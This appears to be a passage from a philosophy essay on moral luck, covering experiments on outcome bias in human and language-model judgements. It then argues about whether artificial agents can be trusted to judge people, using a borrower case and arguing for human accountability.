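Side-by-side judgements may also be biased, because people who read two nearly identical stories may guess that the researchers are checking for consistency and answer accordingly. Kneer and Machery got similar results when they asked about the general principle without any story, but people who want to seem fair might favour equal treatment there too.

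Kneer and Machery conclude that hardly anyone shares the intuition behind the puzzle of moral luck, so perhaps there is no puzzle. Their results weaken any argument for moral luck that appeals to common opinion about blameworthiness. But they do not show that common opinion is right, and Hartman's argument from the three assassins was meant for readers who already think the two drivers are equally to blame. The results also do not cover luck in circumstances or character, since Anna and Beth differ only in what happened next. People in ordinary life rarely compare an Anna with a Beth, so hindsight will continue to influence whom they blame.

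Punishment follows a different pattern. In Kneer and Machery's experiments, the outcome still affected punishment directly after they controlled for negligence and probability. *They should have known better* reports a similar result from a study in which 341 people judged a driver. The outcome had a fairly small effect on blame and wrongness, mostly because people thought the unlucky driver was more negligent. But most people assigned severe punishment when, and only when, the driver was negligent and the outcome was also bad. Although Nagel offered his rule of multiplying fault by harm for culpability, it seems to fit people's judgments about punishment better.

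Outcomes do not always make much difference. Nobes and Panagiotaki asked 300 people about someone who kills a suspected intruder with a bat or a gun. The dead man turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. The dead man's identity only slightly affected judgements of punishment, blame and wrongness, which depended heavily on how negligent participants thought the killer had been.

### The agent's own verdict

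In his converse problem, Buechner assumes that luck changes how the jogger judges himself but not how onlookers judge him. Experiments so far have tested only onlookers, and the results count against his assumption about them. When onlookers see a single case, as they usually do, luck changes their judgement too. Their judgements are closer to what Buechner describes when they compare a lucky case with an unlucky one.

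This suggests another explanation for the jogger's leniency. When he gets home safely, he considers only the harmless run, while a critic who says he could have broken someone's hip compares that run with a worse one. They may disagree because only the critic makes this comparison, not because the jogger is the one who ran. Kneer and Machery gave 140 people a single toymaker story and told them to imagine both endings. Most then judged wrongness and blame to be the same in both. Imagining a collision might correct the jogger's verdict in the same way.

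Agent-regret, which Rachana Kamtekar and Shaun Nichols discuss in *Agent-Regret and Accidental Agency* (2019), suggests that being the one who acted does not always make people easier on themselves. This runs counter to the converse problem but does not refute Buechner, because Williams's lorry driver, unlike the jogger, is faultless.

People do excuse themselves in other situations. In an experiment by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2007), people could take a short, easy task and leave a long, tedious one to a stranger, or let chance decide who got which. Most took the easy task. They rated their own conduct as fairer than observers rated the same conduct in somebody else. This supports one part of Buechner's account, the gap between the agent's and the observer's verdicts, but luck played no part in the result. The case resembles that of the employee who pads her expenses.

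To support the converse problem, an experiment would have to vary both the outcome and who is judging, and show that a lucky outcome makes people more lenient about their own acts than about the same acts by others. None of these experiments did this, so the pattern Buechner assumes about the jogger remains a conjecture.

### Blame for a robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether luck affects blame for artificial agents. They asked 513 people in the United States about a case in which "Jarvis" manages the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co. In different versions, Jarvis is a human employee, another company, or an AI robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, and either knows this or does not. In a dry season many people become seriously ill, and in a rainy season the rain dilutes the fertiliser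 and nobody does. Each person read one of the 12 versions.

What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on blame. People were roughly as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as that the human did, and they did not prefer weaker phrases, such as "had information", for the robot when offered them. Participants did not seem to doubt that a robot can know things, though philosophers may. Their answers are evidence of how people talk and assign blame, but they don't show whether robots can know anything.

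The weather had a surprising effect. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, and less than they blamed it when nobody fell ill. Bad luck therefore seemed to reduce the robot's blame, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. The evidence is thin. Each version had only about 43 people, and the inverse outcome effect was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (*p* = 0.078). Someone should repeat the experiment with many more people before drawing conclusions from it.

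Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation is that people want to avoid a responsibility gap. They suggest that people are willing to blame the robot when nobody has been hurt, but look for a human who is really responsible once there are victims. That would fit Buechner's idea that artificial agents stand in for the people behind them. But the questions were only about Jarvis, not about how much blame Shill & Co. deserved, so the experiment cannot show whether people blamed the company or anyone else more when they blamed Jarvis less.

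By contrast, César Hidalgo and colleagues concluded in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In one of their scenarios, a tsunami is approaching a town, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half the inhabitants for certain or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the attempt to save everyone failed, people judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician. The two results may be compatible, because people can think badly of a machine's decision and still reserve blame for humans.

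Bad outcomes also make people less willing to use a machine. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm forecast how well students would do, and therefore seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster. This was true even when they had seen it do better than the human. Nobody can predict perfectly how students will do, so some of the algorithm's errors were bad luck. The experiment measured reliance, not blame, but rejecting the better forecaster because of such errors resembles outcome bias.

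### Language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given language models pairs of cases that differ only in outcome and asked who is more to blame. The closest evidence is from 2023 models, which companies have since replaced. Almeida and colleagues gave Kneer and Skoczeń's cases to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b, collecting up to 100 answers from each.

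When the models saw one outcome at a time, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 judged the unlucky agent more harshly on every question. The effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, whereas the largest effect among people was 0.83. Gemini Pro gave only 28 usable answers, and the outcome affected only its estimates of probability.

These figures exaggerate how differently the models and people judged, because *d* depends on the spread of the answers. Suppose that a bad outcome raises the average blame by one point. With a spread of 1.6, about what Almeida and colleagues found among people, *d* is 1 / 1.6 ≈ 0.6. A hundred answers from one model are more like one person's repeated answers than the answers of a hundred people, so they may vary much less. If their spread is 0.25, *d* is 1 / 0.25 = 4.

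When the models saw both outcomes, GPT-4 put the probability of harm at 50% in both cases in all 99 of its usable answers. It rated the lucky and unlucky agents about equally reckless and negligent, but still assigned the unlucky one more blame and punishment. A philosopher who accepts moral luck would give the same verdict. For Claude 2.1, comparing the cases increased the outcome's effect on blame from 4.47 to 6.37, while Gemini Pro showed no significant difference in blame. Comparing the cases removes most of the outcome effect in people, but it had no consistent effect on these models. It would be unsafe to assume that current models behave like any of them.

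*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests whether newer models learn the wrong lesson from bad luck. Many AI agents write notes about their past runs and read them before the next one. Nakayashiki built 256 artificial tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools and a log of the tools' past performance. In the main test, the agent had used the more reliable tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

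One more failure should hardly affect the choice between the tools. If the better tool has worked in 270 of 300 runs, another failure lowers its success rate from 90% to 270 / 301 ≈ 89.7%, while the worse tool succeeded at most 70% of the time. Yet across the 11 models, they chose the worse tool in 11.6% of sessions that included the lesson from the failure, compared with 0.4% of sessions that included an irrelevant note instead. The models were told in both cases that the last run had failed, so the difference came from the lesson.

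Some of these choices were defensible, because when the log had no information on whether failures were independent, a recent failure might be a sign that the tool had developed a fault. The effect was about 18 percentage points in that case. It was about 4 points when failures were identified in the log as independent, where that reason did not apply. When the worse tool happened to succeed, the corresponding estimate was only 0.2 points, although Nakayashiki warns that this does not show that lessons from lucky successes are harmless.

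Bad luck affected the next choice of six models: Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For the other five (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5), the analysis ruled out an effect of 10 points or more, but not a smaller one. This comparison was exploratory, and the study is a single-author preprint that used simple, invented tasks.

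These results show that some current models treat a sound decision as a mistake because it turned out badly. They do not show how current models would judge Anna and Beth, because choosing a different tool is not the same as blaming someone. Nakayashiki also told the models to judge each decision only by what was known before the outcome, as people who deny moral luck say we should judge a driver. This reduced the share of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Another instruction was the same after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. It reduced the share to 3.1%.

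## The argument against trusting artificial agents where luck matters

Buechner concludes that it is irrational to trust artificial agents in cases of moral luck or converse moral luck, because he thinks they can never take a first-person standpoint. Better instructions or better models may stop agents from learning the wrong lesson from bad luck, but no improvement could remove this reason for distrust.

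### The argument in steps

Buechner does not set out his argument formally, but we can reconstruct it in six steps:

1. To judge a person soundly in a case of moral luck or converse moral luck, an agent must take account of both the first-person standpoint and the objective one.
2. Artificial agents can take only the objective standpoint.
3. So artificial agents cannot judge people soundly in these cases.
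4. People know this about artificial agents.
5. It is irrational to trust an agent with something that one knows it cannot do soundly.
6. So it is irrational for people to trust artificial agents in these cases.

The argument concerns people who face the problem of moral luck and have to deal with an artificial agent. Buechner says we should be wary because we know that artificial agents cannot understand a person's motivations from the first-person standpoint. He denies that artificial agents face the problem of moral luck themselves, and the argument does not require that they do.

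His other, shorter argument is that artificial agents do not understand what it is to have a normative expectation. This has nothing to do with luck, so only the longer argument explains why luck should make a difference. If this lack of understanding were enough to make trust irrational, it would also be irrational to trust an artificial agent to pay a phone bill, unless the agent was a surrogate for responsible people at a bank. Buechner says we need to examine whether artificial agents can still be surrogates when moral luck is involved, but his closing argument does not mention surrogates.

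### Excuses and trust

Buechner considers the objection that artificial agents cannot help lacking a first-person standpoint, so perhaps we should excuse them for it and trust them anyway. The objector compares this incapacity to coercion. A cashier forced to hand over money at gunpoint is not to blame, and the objector says that nature has similarly coerced an artificial agent by failing to give it what it needs to take a first-person standpoint.

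Buechner first answers that coercion comes from outside, whereas this incapacity is part of what the agent is. He sees that this does not settle the matter, because dementia is also part of a person and does excuse people. If a man with dementia pushed a rude shop assistant, who fell and seriously injured his head, most people would say the man was not responsible because he could not understand the law or what he had done. Buechner's better answer is that excusing someone for a wrong is different from entrusting him with a task.

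This answer is right. Trust depends on what we expect someone to do, so an excuse for what they have done restores trust only if the cause is unlikely to recur. The cashier can go back to work the next morning because nobody is likely to point a gun at her again. The man has just as good an excuse, but he will still have dementia tomorrow. If artificial agents permanently lack something a task requires, the fact that they cannot help it is no reason to trust them with the task.

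However, the answer does not show that judging people in cases of luck requires a first-person standpoint. Someone can lack an ability that one task requires and still do another well. For example, we might not ask a colour-blind accountant to match paint, but he can still add up a bill. To find out what judging people in cases of luck requires, we need an example of an artificial agent doing it.

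### The borrower

In Buechner's example, an artificial agent compiles a database on a man and finds that he has made several risky and foolish financial decisions. It concludes that he is not competent to make sound financial decisions. The man accepts that his decisions were foolish, but he remembers that he was under pressure at home and at work when he made them, and thinks he should be trusted now. The agent reports him to a network of other artificial agents, and he gets a low rating for decisions such as taking out a business loan.

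The argument's conclusion is that people should distrust artificial agents, but in this case the agents distrust a person. The two are connected because the man has good reason not to count on such a network to treat him fairly.

We can check his complaint with some invented numbers. Suppose the database contains ten decisions. He made five under pressure, and four of them were bad. He made the other five in normal circumstances, and one was bad. An agent that ignores the circumstances will find 5 bad decisions out of 10, a rate of 50%. But the bank wants to know how likely his *next* decision is to be bad. If *p* is the chance that he will be under pressure again, the answer is

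0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*).

If there is a 10% chance that the pressure will recur, the expected rate is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. If there is a 50% chance, it is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, the same as the rate that ignores the circumstances. In the first case, the man's excuse works like the cashier's, since the cause of his bad decisions has mostly gone away. In the second case, the excuse may be just as good, but it gives the bank no reason to expect him to do better than his overall record.

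The man may also be too hopeful about *p*. Starting a business with borrowed money is stressful, so the loan might bring back the pressure that led to his earlier mistakes. If it raised the chance of pressure to 80%, the expected rate would be 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%, and even the low rating would be too generous.

The agent can do all of this without a first-person standpoint. It needs another column in its database, recording whether the man was under pressure when he made each decision, and an estimate of how likely the pressure is to return. The bank could fill in much of the column by checking the dates of his decisions against those of a divorce, an illness in the family or a threatened redundancy.

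A human loan officer with the original database would probably also have marked the borrower down. Buechner concedes that the artificial agent's verdict is "perhaps the same judgment that a human agent would make", but adds that a human being can choose to keep or discard the first-person standpoint. The loan officer's first-person standpoint, however, is on her own life. She did not live through the borrower's bad year, so she can only learn about it from him, other people or records.

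### What recorded facts leave out

Some important facts may never reach the database. The borrower might have signed a bad contract after sitting up for three nights with a sick child, and no official document would mention it, but he can tell the bank. Buechner allows that, if artificial agents can have beliefs at all, they can understand that another agent has a certain belief, as long as the description contains no "I" or "me". So an artificial agent could consider this borrower's reasons, such as his belief that he would lose his house unless he signed that week, without sharing his standpoint.

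An artificial agent might still fail to ask about a person's circumstances. Buechner describes one that has to find the best summer flat for someone. Because it cannot imagine being the holidaymaker, it may choose a flat only because it is cheap. A human assistant might imagine carrying a pushchair up four flights of stairs and ask whether there was a lift. But the agent could ask the same question if it had learned that families with small children often complain about stairs. Imagination can also mislead people. A loan officer who coped well with her own divorce may assume that a divorced borrower could have coped too.

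It is harder to replace an understanding of how difficult the borrower's situation was. To decide whether pressure *excuses* a foolish decision, we need some idea of how well a reasonable person could have thought under it. Someone who has been through a similar year may understand this in a way she cannot easily put into a report. This is the most plausible advantage of a first-person standpoint, although it matters more for judging how much to blame the borrower than for predicting whether he will repay the loan. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since most historians who judge soldiers for panicking under fire have only read about what that is like.

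The borrower might also promise not to sign anything important while he is under strain. To him this is a decision, but the bank has to treat it partly as evidence about what he will do, and so would a human manager. A manager can also accept the promise, and he would then let her down by breaking it. On Buechner's view, an artificial agent could only record the promise, because it does not understand what it means for someone to owe it anything. This may not matter much if he makes the promise to the bank rather than to the agent.

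### When the record is unfair

Adding a column for pressure will not help if the descriptions in the other columns are unfair. Radoilska (2020), in *Circumstance, Answerability and Luck*, discusses a kind of bad luck that affects how others describe a person's actions. She calls it deep circumstantial luck because it recurs in many situations.

In her example, two news photographs taken after a natural disaster each show a man wading through chest-deep water with food. The caption for the light-skinned man says that he found the food in a local shop, and the caption for the dark-skinned man says that he looted it. The men seem to have done the same thing, and neither had any control over his caption.

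This luck is hard to detect because it is so regular. People have no reason to think they are lucky when others usually describe their actions fairly. Unlucky people who protest may be described unfairly again, as aggressive or overreacting. Radoilska compares this with an example from the philosopher Rae Langton. An actor on stage sees that the theatre is on fire and shouts a warning, but the audience takes it for part of the play and applauds.

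Radoilska thinks that people in this position face distrust more than blame. Someone who has done wrong can make up for it by meeting the demands of those who blame him. Distrust is vaguer and may come with no standard that the distrusted person could meet, so his efforts to correct it often achieve nothing or make things worse.

A shared credit rating could have the same effect. Suppose that five lenders assess the borrower independently, and that each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing him. The chance that all five will refuse is

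0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. If all five copy a single rating that has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them will wrongly refuse him is 20%. If lenders also treat each refusal as new evidence against him, and his complaints as signs of a difficult customer, his rating will keep falling although he has done nothing more.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, discusses the unfair results of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders in the United States will reoffend. It wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black people than for white people, and it made the opposite mistake more often for white people. Susienka explains that some of the data it used served as proxies for race. The company that owns COMPAS rejects many of the criticisms.

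However, people can also write unfair captions without help from artificial agents. Radoilska points out that we notice the effects of deep circumstantial luck only when we compare the people it helps with the people it harms. A program that compared thousands of captions might find these effects more easily than a reader who sees only one, provided someone told it to look for them. Her account therefore gives no general reason to prefer human judges, but it does suggest that the borrower should be able to challenge the word "reckless" in his file as well as the number calculated from it.

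### Whether people judge any better

Buechner's first premise is that sound judgement requires both standpoints. But he also denies that people have a neutral position from which to weigh them against each other. If sound judgement means weighing the two correctly, then by his own account people cannot do it either, and we should distrust human bank managers for the same reason. If it only means taking both into account, an artificial agent could do so by considering the borrower's explanation alongside his record.

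A defender of Buechner could say that a person who is drawn to both standpoints at least knows that they need to be weighed. A loan officer who has made foolish decisions under strain may hesitate before refusing a customer with a bad record. That hesitation is valuable, but a bank could get much the same result by requiring any system to ask a customer for an explanation before lowering his rating.

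The jogger's case also shows that a first-person standpoint can make judgement worse. He was too easy on himself because he had felt in control. We would not let him decide how reckless he had been, just as courts do not let people judge their own cases. An artificial agent that did not share his confidence might judge him more fairly, although hindsight could bias it, as it biases people.

The borrower and the jogger were both good sources of evidence, since the borrower knew about the pressure he had been under and the jogger knew that he had been tired and unsteady. But both had an interest in how much this evidence should count. It makes sense to ask them what happened and let somebody else reach the verdict, which is roughly what a fair hearing does. The judge doesn't need to have been in their position to do this.

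The premise that people *know* about the limits of artificial agents is also doubtful, and Buechner supplies some of the evidence against it. Some users of Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's early AI program that imitated a therapist, thought that it understood them and sympathised. Buechner says that people who make this mistake act irrationally without being able to realise it. But a user with plausible evidence that a system understands her is not obviously irrational, even if she is wrong. Buechner could restrict the premise to people who accept his view of the self, but they would still be relying on a claim whose full defence is unpublished, so most careful readers should be unsure whether it is true.

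Someone who is unsure can still have good reason to *rely* on an artificial agent. Suppose a bank tests its system on thousands of past customers and finds that its forecasts are as accurate for those who had been under pressure as for everyone else. A new customer can then reasonably expect an accurate forecast, whatever she thinks about selves. Buechner could reply that this is reliance and not trust. But if he accepts such reliance, his conclusion is no longer a reason to keep artificial agents out of these cases, only a reason not to think that the agents themselves owe us anything.

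Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, treat trustworthiness as a property of a network in which people still play a fundamental role, not of the artificial system alone. This fits the borrower's case, because even if the forecasts are usually accurate, he needs to know whether someone at the bank will listen if his is wrong.

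### Someone to answer for the judgement

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that a moral decision belongs to a particular person in a way that a calculation does not. In his example, Adam must decide whether doctors should continue treating his father, who is in a coma. With further treatment, his father will probably live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam enters the details into an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly.

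Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who takes a garage's advice about his car. Brian and Charles are behaving sensibly. If the garage turns out to be wrong, Charles can tell himself that he acted on the best information he had. Adam cannot console himself in this way, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision, regardless of the app's advice.

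Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita's idea that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person giving it. A woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father can stand behind her advice to Adam. Machines have not had lives of this kind, and Sparrow finds it hard to imagine one ever feeling remorse. He concludes that machines cannot make moral decisions, so their designers or users are responsible for what the machines do.

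The claim about remorse is the part of the argument most open to dispute, since it depends on what we can imagine and on Sparrow's view that remorse requires a face and body able to express it. But we can accept his conclusion about designers and users without accepting that claim. Even if a bank's system could feel remorse, the managers who chose to use it would still be accountable to the borrower.

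The bank's decision is partly like Brian's and partly like Adam's. Forecasting whether the borrower will make another bad decision is a calculation, and the bank should use whatever method does it best. But someone also has to decide whether it is fair to hold his worst year against him, and how much risk is acceptable. Susienka notes that a bank may design its system to avoid bad loans even if this means turning away some good borrowers. If the bank refuses everyone whose expected rate of bad decisions is above 25%, it will refuse our borrower, whose expected rate is 26%. That limit does not follow from the calculation, and whoever chose it should be able to defend it to him.

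Susienka goes further than Sparrow in arguing that a human being must "bear the moral weight" of some high-stakes decisions, even if an AI system would reach the same conclusion as human experts. Someone who faces life in prison, or whose insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for their life. Otherwise, she thinks, we fail to respect their dignity. She therefore supports a right to a human decision in at least some of these cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones.

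This is a better reason for caution than Buechner's, because it does not assume that artificial agents judge badly. But upholding the right could harm patients. Suppose that human officials wrongly refuse treatment to 10 in every 100 patients who should get it, and an artificial system wrongly refuses 5. If we insist that the officials decide, 5 more patients in every 100 will go without treatment, and they might have preferred accuracy. An official who handles 200 files a day may not give any patient's life much thought either.

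An insurer could meet much of Susienka's concern by using the system to assess each case and giving a named official the time and authority to overrule it. But the official may approve whatever the system recommends. Susienka points out that nobody intended COMPAS to make decisions by itself, but people have often used it that way.

Managers may also have an incentive to leave decisions to artificial agents. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports experimental evidence that people may judge someone more leniently after a bad outcome if he delegated the task to an artificial agent rather than a human, though it calls for others to replicate the finding in different settings. If the finding holds up, a manager who wants to avoid criticism has a reason to let the system refuse the loan, and the borrower has a reason to want the law to hold the manager responsible.

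### Judging, advising and acting alone

When an artificial agent helps to judge a person, these arguments support that person's right to explain their circumstances to a responsible human. That human must be able to change both the verdict and the description it was based on. Because lenders share ratings, the bank should also have to send any correction to everyone who received the original. The agent can still collect the facts, ask the borrower for his side and calculate the risk. For a minor decision, such as whether a shop lets him pay for a kettle in instalments, an automatic answer with a right of appeal seems enough.

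The case for involving a person is stronger when the judgement is about blame. Radoilska argues that judging someone is itself a morally significant act, which the person judged may reply to and the person judging may have to answer for. If an artificial agent tells the jogger that he behaved disgracefully, he should be able to take his objection to someone who is prepared to defend or withdraw the charge.

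An artificial agent that only gives advice leaves the decision to the person who asked for it. Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, answers Sparrow with a different version of Adam's story. In Gogoshin's version, an AI called Hal has spent so much time with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam agonises over his father's treatment, runs out of time, and realises that nobody knows him as well as Hal. He asks Hal which choice best fits his and his father's values, and accepts that he alone will be responsible for the outcome.

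Adam's behaviour seems much less objectionable in this version, partly because Hal has more information than the app did and partly because Adam takes the decision seriously. Babushkina similarly describes AI as "a sort of epistemic plug" in the decisions of human moral agents, which suggests that AI can contribute knowledge while the humans decide.

Sparrow would still say that Hal has no moral authority. He remarks that the same words can be profound when a morally admirable person says them and banal on a tea towel. Gogoshin replies that she might see an important moral message on a tea towel, think about it and decide to follow it without knowing who put it there. They can both be right, because people want different things from advice. If Williams's lorry driver asks a chatbot whether he is to blame for the child's death, it can correctly explain that he is not, but the same explanation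 would probably comfort him more if it came from another driver who had been through the same thing.

An adviser can also go wrong by adopting the user's standpoint too readily. If the jogger asks a chatbot whether he did anything wrong, he may mention that he felt in control and leave out how tired he was. A chatbot that accepts his account will probably be as lenient as he is. It needs a more objective view of the run, so its lack of a first-person standpoint is not the problem here. A good adviser would ask how crowded the pavement was and whether the jogger had noticed anything that should have made him slow down.

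When an artificial agent acts alone, the people affected cannot give their side first. Suppose the bank's agent detects one night that the borrower is spending as he did in his bad year and freezes his account, and his rent payment fails the next morning. He might have had a good explanation, but a hearing the following week could come too late to prevent trouble with his landlord. His protection depends mostly on what people at the bank did in advance, including which actions they allowed the agent to take and who agreed to answer for them.

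Sparrow holds designers or users responsible even for moral questions they could not anticipate, and thinks this may be a strong reason not to use AI when the stakes are high. But Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, argue that we have strong reasons to continue developing artificial moral agents responsibly. An agent that recognised that freezing an account could make someone lose his home would be safer than one that did not, whether or not it could feel remorse. The borrower would still need someone to answer for its mistakes, though. The bank could let the agent hold an unusual payment for an hour and alert an employee, who would call him before deciding whether to freeze the account.
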